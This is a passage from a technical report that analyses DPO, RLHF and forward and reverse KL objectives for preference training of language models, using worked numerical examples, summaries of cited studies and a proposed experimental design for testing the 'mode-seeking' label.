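Suppose the reference model gives each of three responses a probability of 1/3. The dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂, and β = 1. The reference probabilities cancel, so the DPO loss is

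−log σ(log(π(y₁)/π(y₂))) = log(1 + π(y₂)/π(y₁)).

The policies (0.9, 0.0009, 0.0991) and (0.01, 0.00001, 0.98999) both make y₁ 1,000 times as likely as y₂, so both have a loss of about 0.001. The first policy produces the preferred response, y₁, 90% of the time, while the second produces y₃, which nobody has judged, about 99% of the time. Because the loss does not distinguish between these policies, neither "mode-seeking" nor "mass-covering" describes it.

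The loss also has no minimum, because it keeps falling toward zero as the ratio of y₁'s probability to y₂'s grows. If the true rewards are 1, 0 and 1, the tilted target is (0.422, 0.155, 0.422). Its loss on this comparison is 0.313, far higher than the loss of either policy above.

Changing β only changes how quickly the loss falls as the ratio grows. At β = 0.1, the ratio has to reach 10³⁰ before the loss falls to 0.001, while at β = 10 a ratio of 2 is enough. Smoothing the label, as EXO does, would give the ratio a finite optimum but still leave y₃ undetermined.

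The same thing happens when the reference model is already right. If y₁ and y₂ are equally good, the target keeps them equally likely, but training on a single recorded choice between them raises the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the other's without limit. Hu and colleagues point out that moving away from the reference model lowers the DPO loss on virtually any real dataset.

### When the recorded choices have a finite optimum

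Statisticians worked out the general rule for the Bradley–Terry model long before DPO. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, extend a condition that Ford published in 1957. Draw an arrow from i to j whenever i has beaten j at least once. What the data determine about any two responses then depends on the paths between them:

| Paths along the arrows | Fitted probability that i beats j |
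|---|---|
| From i to j and from j to i | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Only from i to j | 1 |
| Neither way | Any value fits equally well |

The rule also applies to DPO with an unrestricted policy. In the example, the pair y₁ and y₂ belongs in the middle row, and both pairs that include y₃ belong in the bottom row. A unique, finite optimum requires paths in both directions between every two responses, which *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes as a strongly connected graph.

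Adding a comparison in which y₂ beat y₃ does not create a finite optimum, since no path leads back to y₁. Adding another in which y₃ beat y₁ completes a cycle. The three choices then cancel, and the unique optimum is the reference model whatever the true rewards are, so a finite optimum can still be a poor estimate.

Collecting several labels for each pair makes a finite optimum more likely, because the labels are less likely to all agree. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.731, ten labels all agree about 4% of the time, compared with 60% if the probability is 0.95. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) reviews earlier conditions for a finite optimum, which require enough comparisons and a small range of true scores. Some public preference datasets have just two responses and one label for each prompt, so every other possible response is in the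 bottom row of the table.

### Reward model distillation

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the one-comparison result. It assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. The DPO loss then reaches its lowest value exactly when every rejected response has zero probability and every preferred response has a nonzero probability, however small. Responses outside the dataset can therefore have almost all the probability. The path that training takes determines which of these policies it approaches, and the preferred responses can lose probability along the way.

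A real language model shares parameters between responses, so it can't adjust each one separately. Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumption is still fairly realistic, because a model has billions of parameters and most pairs have only one or a few labels.

Their remedy is to train a reward model r̂ on the comparisons and then fit the policy's implied reward differences to the reward model's, by minimizing

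E[ (r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) − β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) + β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)))² ].

If r̂ scores y₁ two units above y₂, the distillation loss is zero when y₁ is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as y₂, and a larger ratio raises the loss. But the reward model's loss has no finite optimum on one comparison either, so distillation depends on early stopping or regularization to keep the reward model's scores moderate.

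Distillation also leaves y₃ undetermined if it uses only this pair. The reward model can score new pairs without more human labels, and Fisch and colleagues prove that distilling on pairs that cover every combination of responses gives the RLHF optimum for that reward model. However, they describe reusing the original preference pairs as the natural choice, and those pairs do not cover every combination.

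A second remedy, which they call pessimistic, adds the regularizer KL(π_ref‖π) to either loss. It comes from maximizing the worst-case result over a set of plausible reward models. Working out the optimum for the one-comparison example shows what each remedy determines. The bottom row of the table uses the opposite regularizer for comparison.

| Objective | Best policy for y₁, y₂, y₃ |
|---|---|
| DPO | None; the loss falls as π(y₂)/π(y₁) approaches zero |
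| Distillation, reward gap of 2 | Any policy with π(y₁) = 7.4 π(y₂) |
| DPO + 0.1 KL(π_ref‖π) | (0.646, 0.021, 0.333) |
| DPO + 0.1 KL(π‖π_ref) | (0.500, 0.000000001, 0.500) |

Either regularizer gives a single, finite optimum. KL(π_ref‖π) keeps y₃ at its reference probability and moves the loser's probability to the winner. KL(π‖π_ref) splits the loser's probability between the winner and y₃.

These results assume that the regularizer includes every response. When Fisch and colleagues analyze the optimum of pessimistic DPO, they estimate KL(π_ref‖π) using only the responses in the preference pairs. In the example, that estimate would drive the probability of y₃ to zero.

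The main experiment trained PaLM-2-XS, a Google language model, to summarize Reddit posts. A reward model supplied the true preferences, and 30,000 comparisons were selected so that the longer summary won a chosen share of the time, from 20% to 80%. When it won half the time or less, every distillation method earned significantly more reward than DPO. Distilling from an ensemble of reward models generally worked best in those cases.

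This is evidence that distillation helps with biased data, but it is weaker evidence about unbounded optima. Fisch and colleagues trained the ensemble's members on subsets with different length biases, which built in a correction for the bias they were testing. Pessimistic DPO, which also has a finite optimum, showed no benefit over the distillation methods. Fisch and colleagues also selected models using a validation set, which may have kept ordinary DPO from getting close to a degenerate policy. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the ensemble method beat the SFT model 65.8% of the time and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time.

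### The coverage that DPO and RLHF need

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ask how much of the response space a dataset must cover before each method approaches the RLHF optimum. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, that the response pairs come from the reference model, and that the learned rewards have a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference model's responses.

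Their condition for DPO is global coverage, meaning no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does. If policies are unrestricted, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Under global coverage, DPO's shortfall in the RLHF objective J is at most a constant times C√ε. Without it, some policy meets the accuracy assumption but has J = −∞.

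The proof uses three responses, one of which the reference model never produces. For example, suppose the reference model is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the tilted target is (0.746, 0.254, 0), and β = 1. If the policy's implied rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both 0.1 too low, their probabilities fall to 0.675 and 0.230. The remaining 0.095 goes to y₃, which makes KL(π‖π_ref) infinite. At β = 0.1, the same reward error would put 0.63 on y₃.

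In the β = 1 case, the policy and the target have the same pairwise loss, so the DPO loss did not favor the policy over the target. The result looks like mass-covering behavior because the policy covers the target and also puts probability outside the target's support. This makes the reverse KL from the target infinite, while the forward KL is only 0.1.

RLHF requires a weaker coverage condition. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the RLHF policy's KL(π‖π_ref) is at most 2R′/β. Coverage then only has to hold for policies that satisfy this KL bound, with a constant C′ that is never larger than C, and the shortfall is at most a constant times C′√ε. Developers often clip or normalize rewards, so bounded scores are a realistic assumption. DPO has no comparable limit because its implied reward is a log ratio, which can be arbitrarily large.

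For language models, the difference is one of degree. Global coverage holds in principle because no sequence has zero probability, but C can be enormous. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.1, the response has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and C must be at least 10¹⁰⁰. C′ can also be very large. With R′ = 5 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 100, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL still allows exponentially large probability ratios. Their negative result shows only that a bad policy can fit the data, not that DPO training will find it.

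Shared parameters can make up for missing comparisons. Suppose a response's reward equals a single feature, which is 1 for y₁, 0 for y₂ and 2 for y₃, and the policy can only tilt the reference model by that feature. Enough comparisons of y₁ with y₂ then determine the reward of y₃. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, DPO gives (0.245, 0.090, 0.665), which is the tilted target, even though no comparison included y₃. Song and colleagues prove a result of this kind for linear features. If the reward of y₃ did not follow the feature, the same generalization would lead DPO to the wrong policy.

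Song and colleagues also propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds λ KL(π‖π_ref) to the DPO loss and estimates it from unlabeled on-policy samples. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the TL;DR summarization data, using GPT-4 as the judge. HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL from the reference model of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. The added penalty controls responses outside the dataset, in line with their theory, but it also changes the population optimum, so the improvement could come partly from a target closer to the reference model. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, and they suggest that learned reward functions may generalize better in ways their theory doesn't cover.

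### Few samples in forward-KL fitting and RLHF

Forward-KL fitting matches the policy to the available samples. In the running example, the reference model gives C a probability of 0.2, so five samples miss C about a third of the time. An unrestricted policy fitted to samples that miss C gives it zero probability, although the target gives it 0.268.

A sample of real responses leaves out nearly every possible answer. The unrestricted fit gives probability only to the sampled responses, in proportion to exp(r/β). If the best of 100 sampled responses scores 0.5 above the runner-up and β = 0.1, that response gets at least 60% of the probability. The small sample, not the direction of the KL divergence, can therefore make a policy trained on the "mass-covering" objective repeat one answer most of the time.

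*Beyond RLHF* (2025) rejects direct forward-KL fitting as intractable. Weighting samples from the reference model avoids this problem, but the weights can concentrate on very few responses, as they do here.

RLHF can draw as many on-policy samples as compute allows, but its information about people's preferences still comes from the comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) describes both offline methods and the reward-model stage of RLHF as maximum-likelihood fits to preference data.

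In the one-comparison example, the reward model must assign y₃ a score, but the data don't constrain that score. At β = 1, scores of (2, 0, 0) lead RLHF to (0.787, 0.107, 0.107), while scores of (2, 0, 5) lead to (0.047, 0.006, 0.946). Both reward models fit the comparison equally well. RLHF has a unique optimum for each, so the ambiguity is now in the reward model instead of the policy.

The policy then amplifies the reward model's errors. At β = 0.1, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly rated response by about 148. More on-policy sampling doesn't correct this, because it brings the policy closer to the optimum of the wrong reward.

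### Sampling error when the target is realizable

Once the comparisons connect all the responses and there are enough labels, the remaining problem is ordinary sampling error. Suppose n people compare A with B and each prefers A with probability 0.731. The standard error of the estimated reward difference is roughly

1/√(n × 0.731 × 0.269),

or 0.23 for n = 100 and 0.023 for n = 10,000. The policy divides this difference by β. At β = 0.1, an error of one standard error changes the odds of A over B by a factor of about 9.5 with 100 labels, and by about 1.25 with 10,000. If neither model is restricted, DPO and RLHF make the same error.

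When these errors are small, the KL divergence in either direction is approximately half the variance of the error in the policy's log-probabilities, with the variance taken under the target. With n comparisons, that error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so both divergences shrink in proportion to 1/n. Doubling the number of comparisons should therefore roughly halve the KL from the target in either direction. If a gap doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, it must have another cause, such as a different target or a model that cannot represent the target.

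*Beyond RLHF* proves rates of this form by treating alignment as learning a distribution from comparisons. The paper assumes that people prefer a to b with probability

π*(a)^γ / (π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ).

Here π* is an ideal language model that does not depend on a reference model. It matches this report's tilted target only if the reference model is uniform and β = γ. So when the paper finds that RLHF fails to converge to π*, the cause is RLHF's different target, not greater sampling error.

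The paper studies three estimators. The first maximizes the likelihood of the preferences, much like DPO without a reference model. The second, preference distillation, fits the policy to a reward model's predicted preferences. Both have a forward KL from π* of at most a constant times

(C_Π/γ²) × log(|Π|/δ)/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and C_Π measures how well the data cover the target. The third estimator minimizes reverse KL using a learned reward model, and its bound is

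log(|Π|/δ)/n + (C_R/γ²) × log(|R|/δ)/n,

where |R| and C_R are the corresponding quantities for the reward model. So an estimator that minimizes reverse KL also converges in forward KL at the 1/n rate. Its bound can be smaller than the other two when reward models are simpler than policies, although a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

These theorems exclude the degenerate cases by assumption. The model must be able to represent π*, the set of policies must be finite, and the implied rewards must be bounded. Bounding the rewards prevents the infinite probability ratios that a single label can produce, but the hidden constants grow exponentially with the bound.

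The paper's summarization experiments compare the methods' win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4:

| Method | Uses a reward model | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Preference likelihood | No | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| Preference distillation | Yes | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| RLHF | Yes | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Reverse KL | Yes | 73.0% | 84.0% |

Preference distillation minimizes a forward KL between predicted outcomes, yet it does about as well as reverse-KL minimization. The methods with a reward model do much better than those without one. The basic bounds don't explain this gap, because they are the same for preference likelihood and preference distillation.

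Shi and colleagues offer one explanation for the advantage of a separate reward model. When the reward and the policy are both simple linear functions of the same features of a complete response, they find no difference in how much data RLHF and DPO need. They then construct a two-token task in which only k of the first token's d features affect its reward. The policy may still depend on all d features, because it has to account for what the reference model is likely to write after the first token. With n comparisons, the squared error in the reward differences falls as (k log d)/n for the best sparse reward model and no faster than d/n for DPO. If d = 1,000 and k = 10, the DPO rate is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants.

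The advantage is harder to obtain in practice because the faster rate requires an estimator that limits the number of features directly, which is generally hard to compute. The efficient alternative has a guarantee of √((k log d)/n). The lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least about d², and at that size this guarantee is weaker than d/n.

Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset. Reward models outperformed DPO's implied rewards as the number of comparisons fell, both at judging which response was better and at judging which was safer. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment did not test whether sparse rewards were the reason.

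## Step six: follow the training path

Trained policies can still differ even if the objectives share a target, the model can represent it, and the comparisons determine it. Training takes many small steps, the steps differ between objectives, and developers usually stop before the policy reaches the target. Tajwar and colleagues use "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" to describe these differences during training.

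### One step of gradient descent

Their analysis gives each response its own adjustable logit, so the policy can represent any target. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes log π(y) by

forward KL: η (π*(y) − π(y)) + constant,

reverse KL: η π(y) [ log(π*(y)/π(y)) + KL(π‖π*) ] + constant.

Each constant is the same for every response and keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The other term is the change in the response's logit.

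Suppose the policy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the target is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The table gives the changes per unit of learning rate.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, forward KL | −0.50 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| Logit, reverse KL | −0.47 | +0.18 | +0.29 |
| Log-probability, forward KL | −0.23 | +0.17 | +0.87 |
| Log-probability, reverse KL | −0.27 | +0.38 | +0.50 |

The policy already gives y₂ more probability than the target does. Forward KL lowers its logit, but reverse KL raises it because the bracket in the reverse-KL formula compares a response's log ratio with the policy's average. The log ratio for y₂ is −0.41 and the average is −1.00, so y₂ is less overrepresented than the policy's average response.

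The contrast between the objectives looks larger in the logits than in the probabilities. The probability of y₂ rises at first under both objectives, because the probability that y₁ loses goes to the other two responses. Reverse KL raises y₂ about twice as fast as forward KL does, but raises y₃, the response furthest below its target, a little over half as fast. Later steps lower y₂ again under both objectives.

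### Rare responses and overrated ones

The factor π(y) makes reverse KL slow to raise a good response that the policy rarely produces. With only two responses, one step changes the log-odds of the better one by

forward KL: 2η (π* − π),

reverse KL: 2η π(1 − π) × (target log-odds − current log-odds),

where π and π* are its current and target probabilities. Suppose it starts at 0.001 and its target is 0.9, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.91 at β = 0.1. The first step changes the log-odds by 1.8η under forward KL and 0.018η under reverse KL. At η = 0.1, forward KL takes about 45 steps to bring the response to 50%, and reverse KL takes about 640. If the response starts at 0.5 instead, reverse KL is initially faster, at 1.1η compared with 0.8η.

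These figures assume the same learning rate for both objectives. RLHF multiplies the reverse-KL gradient by β, and optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients further, so you can't tell from the label which training run will finish sooner. But changing an objective's overall learning rate doesn't change how quickly it moves one response relative to another.

Reverse KL is better than forward KL at removing probability from responses that the policy greatly overrates. If the policy gives a token probability 0.02 and the target gives it 0.00002, a gradient step on forward KL lowers the token's logit by about 0.02η, while a step on reverse KL lowers it by about 0.14η when the overall divergence is small.

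*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* compares how fast forward and reverse KL converge in a toy experiment. A student with a free logit for each class was trained to match a heavy-tailed teacher distribution. With 1,000 classes, the two directions differed mainly early in training, and their results were similar by epoch 300. With 50,000 classes, reverse KL converged much faster. The student could represent the teacher in both cases, so the gap at epoch 300 was a difference in speed.

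According to the paper, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed that forward and reverse KL converge to the same optimum in distillation, given enough training. They attribute the difference seen in practice mainly to the limited number of training steps. The paper argues that large vocabularies also contribute, because reverse KL concentrates its updates on tokens to which the student already gives a high probability. The update formulas support this description, since forward KL makes its largest updates where the absolute gap between target and policy is largest, while reverse KL gives little weight to anything the policy rarely produces.

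Different training paths don't always produce a visible difference in quality. In *SelecTKD*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of several KL-based losses on the same training budget. The final win rates were similar, which they attribute to the losses having the same fixed point. But win rates don't measure coverage, so the students could still have differed in the variety of their answers.

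### When reverse KL is more aggressive

Tajwar and colleagues prove that, in three situations, a reverse-KL step favors one response over another more strongly than a forward-KL step does:

| Current policy | Target | Effect of reverse KL, relative to forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ and y₂ equally likely | y₁ clearly more likely | Raises y₁ more relative to y₂ |
| y₁ clearly more likely | Equal, and well above the current probability of y₁ | Favors y₁, which is already more likely |
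| y₁ clearly more likely | Equal, and well below the current probability of y₂ | Lowers y₁ more relative to y₂ |

The theorem does not specify the constants behind "clearly" and "well", and the outcome can depend on them. In the top row, suppose the targets are 0.6 and 0.1. Forward KL widens the gap between the two logits by 0.5η, and reverse KL widens it by 1.79η times the current probability of each response. Reverse KL is therefore more aggressive only if each response already has a probability above 0.28. If each has 0.05, reverse KL widens the gap less than a fifth as fast as forward KL.

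All three cases require at least one response to have substantial probability. Language models often assign substantial probability to a single next token, but rarely to a complete response. The theorem is therefore more informative about token-level distillation than about policies that generate long answers.

The middle row is the closest to what people usually mean by mode-seeking. Suppose the policy is (0.2, 0.05, 0.75) and the target is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Forward KL raises the logits of y₁ and y₂ by 0.25η and 0.40η, which narrows the gap between the two logits. Reverse KL raises them by 0.41η and 0.17η, which widens it. After 400 steps at η = 0.01, the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ are about 0.45 and 0.27 under forward KL, and 0.59 and 0.16 under reverse KL. At that point the reverse-KL policy is more concentrated on one good response, although further training would bring both policies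 to the same target.

### Collapse in a model that can represent its target

Dymetman found a more severe path effect after removing the restriction in the bigram experiment. The new policy could use both earlier tokens when choosing the last one, so it could represent the target exactly. Gradient ascent on the RLHF objective still collapsed at small β, even with exact gradients and no sampling noise. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, which confirms that it depended on the path. Dymetman attributes the collapse to the steep reward gradient early in training, which draws the policy toward a single valid sequence before it can reach the target.

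A calculation with three responses shows how this can happen. Let the rewards be 1, 1 and 0, and the reference model (0.2, 0.05, 0.75). As β approaches zero, the tilted target approaches (0.8, 0.2, 0), which keeps y₁ four times as likely as y₂. When the penalty is negligible, gradient ascent changes each logit at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

Both good responses have the same advantage over the average, but y₁ is four times as likely as y₂, so its logit rises four times as fast. This increases the ratio of their probabilities, which increases the difference in speed again. By the time y₃ has fallen to 1%, y₁ is about 51 times as likely as y₂.

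The KL penalty would eventually restore the ratio to four, but its pull on y₂ is proportional to β and to the probability of y₂. Both are now small, so recovery takes much longer than the collapse did. A run that stops once the reward levels off will end with the collapsed policy.

A warm start from the target for β = 0.5, which is (0.57, 0.14, 0.29), reduces the imbalance but doesn't prevent it, much as Dymetman found. The ratio is still about 19 when y₃ reaches 1%. Forward KL toward (0.8, 0.2, 0) also overshoots, but by less than reverse KL. Its ratio peaks at about 7 and then returns to four.

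This suggests a way to tell a path effect from a sharp target. Lowering β doesn't change the target's probability ratio between equally rewarded responses, so if the model can represent the target and that ratio changes during training, something else must have changed it. In GX-Chen and colleagues' runs that collapsed onto the number 1 or 2, the cause could have been the training path or sampling noise. Training longer and starting from a different policy would test this further, since a path effect should shrink or change while the population optimum stays the same.

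### The case for calling DPO mode-seeking

Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive methods such as DPO do not optimize reverse KL. They call these methods mode-seeking because the methods lower the probability of rejected responses, which they term a negative gradient. They compare an update that raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one with an update that only raises the probability of the preferred response.

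Their lemma states that, for any model, there is a dataset on which the negative gradient makes the margin between the two log-probabilities at least as large as it would be without it. The proof uses the fact that the gradient of log π(y), averaged over the policy's own responses, is zero. If lowering the rejected response's probability reduced the margin for every possible rejected response, this average could not be zero, so there must be at least one rejected response for which it doesn't reduce the margin.

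This result covers only speed on a dataset chosen to suit the model. The margin between a preferred and a rejected response also doesn't measure what happens to other good responses, so a policy could widen the margin quickly and still cover every mode of its target.

They also argue that the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to the policy's current mode. With independent logits, though, a DPO step on one pair changes only two logits, so the probability of every other response is multiplied by the same factor. The most likely of these other responses gains or loses the most probability in absolute terms, but their probabilities relative to each other don't change.

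DPO's path can resemble either KL direction, depending on which pairs people compare. In the example at the start of this section, let the reference model be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and β = 1, so that DPO's target is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). If people compare all three pairs equally often, the first DPO step changes the logits by

(−0.26, −0.04, +0.30) × η,

which is close to half the forward-KL step. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the step is

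(−0.17, +0.08, +0.08) × η.

Like reverse KL, this version of DPO raises the logit of y₂ but is slow to raise that of y₃, because y₃ is rare and few comparisons include it. Both versions of DPO have the same loss formula and optimum, so whether DPO's path is mode-seeking depends on how the pairs were selected.

### The 2024 experiments on speed

Tajwar and colleagues began with a bandit problem, in which a policy chooses a ten-token response and receives a known reward. When the best responses were unlikely under the reference model, the contrastive method IPO achieved a better balance of reward and KL than reward-weighted regression or best-of-N training, which imitates the highest-scoring of several samples. Adding a negative gradient to best-of-N made it perform as well as IPO. IPO's advantage was smaller when the best responses were already likely, and in a one-token version of that case,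 best-of-N did better than IPO.

They then trained language models to write the shortest possible responses. In one version, they also skewed the preference data toward short responses, so that it overlapped less with the reference model's output. The table shows average response lengths, where lower is better.

| Method | Original data | Skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 15.8 |
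| On-policy reward-weighted regression | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Tajwar and colleagues classify all four methods as mode-seeking, so the label cannot explain why the averages in the original task range from 1.0 to 65.5. The spread around the PPO and regression averages was also large. The methods they compared all performed similarly when the best length was the dataset's average, which the reference model already tended to produce.

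DPO also did better than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, both in the short-response tasks and on the general preference datasets AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. But the two methods have different targets. If both responses in a pair come from the reference model, no response can be more than twice as common among the winners as it is under the reference model. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners therefore can't increase any response's probability by more than a factor of two, however long it runs. For best-of-N, the limit is a factor of N.

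Offline reward-weighted regression is a fairer comparison because it has the same population optimum as DPO when both use the same β. DPO also beat it on the short-response tasks, which supports the claim that DPO moves probability faster when the best responses are rare. However, the experiments measured reward and did not measure how many different good responses the policies retained.

### Why preferred responses can lose probability

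DPO's loss rewards a larger gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and both can lose probability while the gap grows. With independent logits and a single pair, the preferred response always gains. A language model shares parameters between responses, so lowering one also affects others. To a first approximation, a step on one pair changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

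‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l,

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The preferred response falls when g_l points in a similar direction to g_w and is large enough for the product to exceed ‖g_w‖².

For example, suppose a phrase appears once in the preferred response, twice in the rejected one and never in a third. The model has one parameter, θ, that controls how much it favors the phrase, so the three probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^(2θ), 1). DPO can widen the gap only by lowering θ:

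| θ | Preferred | Rejected | Third response | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.693 |
| −1 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.313 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.950 | 0.049 |

Nearly all the probability goes to a response that nobody judged, which is not necessarily an error. In the earlier example of a reward that follows a single feature, the unjudged response was the best, and the policy at θ = −1 is the tilted target. Any response loses probability at the optimum if its reward is below β log Z, even if it won its comparison.

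Supervised fine-tuning before DPO can also make a fall in the log-probability of preferred responses unavoidable. If the reference model exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses, the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. Any change to the policy then lowers the average log-probability of preferred responses. Tajwar and colleagues cite this result from concurrent work, but point out that typical training doesn't meet the condition exactly and that the log-probability often falls anyway.

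In Tajwar and colleagues' bandit experiments, IPO raised the probability of the preferred responses when there were few prompts relative to the model's capacity. With more prompts, the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell, and responses outside the dataset became more likely. DPO lowered the probability of both with Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, but with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback it raised the preferred responses and lowered the rejected ones. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's pairs differ more in meaning and that the larger model can separate them. Since the model and the dataset changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

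In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation based on the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative with respect to it grows without limit when β < 1, while the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability approaches zero. They conclude that DPO gradually stops promoting preferred responses and only suppresses rejected ones.

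However, training changes the probabilities only by changing the model's parameters. The loss's derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, and both approach zero as the margin grows. Yan and colleagues also argue that reward models avoid the problem because their gradients are balanced between the two rewards, but DPO's gradients are balanced in the same way with respect to its implied rewards. Their other explanation, that the two responses share many tokens and patterns, fits the shared-parameter calculation better.

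In a toy experiment by Yan and colleagues, a small neural network learned to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the comparisons. At first, DPO made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With further training, the preferred responses also became less likely, while the unseen ones became more likely. Someone testing whether DPO promotes preferred responses would therefore reach opposite conclusions from an early checkpoint and a late one. Yan and colleagues note that the toy model was trained on the same comparisons many times, while developers typically run DPO for a single epoch.

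The starting probabilities mattered too. When the preferred and rejected responses both started at 0.12, the preferred ones peaked at about 0.6 and little probability went to unseen responses. The effects were stronger when responses in the pairs started at 0.02, which imitates training on text from another source.

Yan and colleagues tested the same idea on math problems with two Baichuan2 models. GPT-4 graded the solutions, and the table shows the share that earned full marks.

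| Source of the training pairs | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both responses from the model | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Only the rejected response from the model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Only the preferred response from the model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Neither response from the model | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs from the model itself worked best at both sizes, and rejected responses lost probability most slowly in those runs. But the 33B model did better with two outside responses than with one, which the toy experiment would not predict. The sources also differed in quality and style, so the starting probabilities may not fully explain the difference in results.

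Yan and colleagues try to slow the fall in rejected responses' probability by using a smaller β for the rejected response than for the preferred one. In a poetry task, this helped until the rejected response's β became too small, and then performance worsened. The change also alters the target. If two responses are equally good and each wins half the comparisons, ordinary DPO keeps their ratio at its reference-model value, and raising both probabilities doesn't lower the loss. With unequal values of β, the loss keeps falling as both probabilities rise, so the method favors whatever responses appear in the dataset.

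## Step seven: test the label on language models

A policy can end up narrow because of a sharp target, limited capacity, too little data or an unfinished run. Researchers can't identify the cause from the policy's outputs alone, but they can with a controlled experiment that uses a target they can compute and changes only the KL direction.

### A target that researchers can compute

Suppose a prompt asks for a three-digit multiple of 7, and the sampler allows only the 900 three-digit numbers. The 128 correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Scoring all 900 numbers with the reference model gives the tilted target exactly. If the reference model is right 30% of the time and β = 0.2, the target is right 98.5% of the time, and the correct answers keep their reference proportions. The share of correct answers that the policy still produces, its entropy, and both KL divergences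 to the target are then sums over the 900 numbers. Adding prompts with other divisors can make the whole set of prompts hard for a small model to fit.

For longer responses, we can estimate both KL divergences from samples instead of computing the sums. With 0/1 rewards, we can sample from the target by drawing responses from the reference model, keeping every correct one, and keeping each incorrect one with probability e^(−1/β). We use these samples to estimate the forward KL and the policy's own samples to estimate the reverse KL. The test needs both estimates because dropping an answer that holds 10% of the target's probability adds only about 0.11 to the reverse KL.

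β has to stay above zero. At β = 0, the target would be the filtered model, which never gives an incorrect answer. Dymetman points out that the reverse KL to that target is infinite for any standard language model, because such models give every response some probability.

Both directions can also use the same samples. If the responses come from the policy, training moves log π(y) in proportion to

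forward KL: π*(y)/π(y) − 1,

reverse KL: log(π*(y)/π(y)).

The direction of the KL divergence changes only the weight on each response. For a response with a probability of 0.1 under the target and 0.001 under the policy, the weight is 99 with forward KL and 4.6 with reverse KL.

Researchers can then vary training steps, data and model size one at a time. Each explanation for a gap between the two trained policies makes a different prediction:

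| Cause of the gap | Should shrink with | Should persist with |
|---|---|---|
| Training path | More steps, or a start nearer the target | More data |
| Too few samples or comparisons | More data | More steps |
| Limited capacity | A larger model | More steps and more data |
| Different targets | Matched targets | More steps, more data and a larger model |

If both methods share a sharp target, there is no gap between their policies. Both policies are narrow and have the target's entropy, and both KLs are close to zero.

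Changing the model's size usually changes the reference model, and therefore the target, so every size should use the same reference distribution. Path effects can also last a long time when β is small, so training should continue until both KLs stop falling, and a second run should start from a different policy.

The mode-seeking label predicts that the reverse-KL policy will lose good answers that the forward-KL policy keeps. The label is wrong for a given setup if the reverse-KL policy keeps the target's proportions, or if both policies are equally narrow.

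The same design works for DPO and online RLHF. Researchers can generate the preference labels from the known reward with the Bradley–Terry model, so both methods have the same target at the same β. Policies that reach this target have the same KL(π‖π_ref), so if the KLs differ at matched β, at least one method has not reached it. Researchers can instead match the methods on KL(π‖π_ref) to compare how much diversity each retains, but the targets may then differ.

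### Pass@k counts successes, not different answers

Many studies measure diversity by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a problem that the policy solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A policy that repeats one correct proof every time has a pass@k of 100% on that problem. A fall in average pass@k therefore means that some problems have become harder for the policy to solve, which is different from losing alternative solutions.

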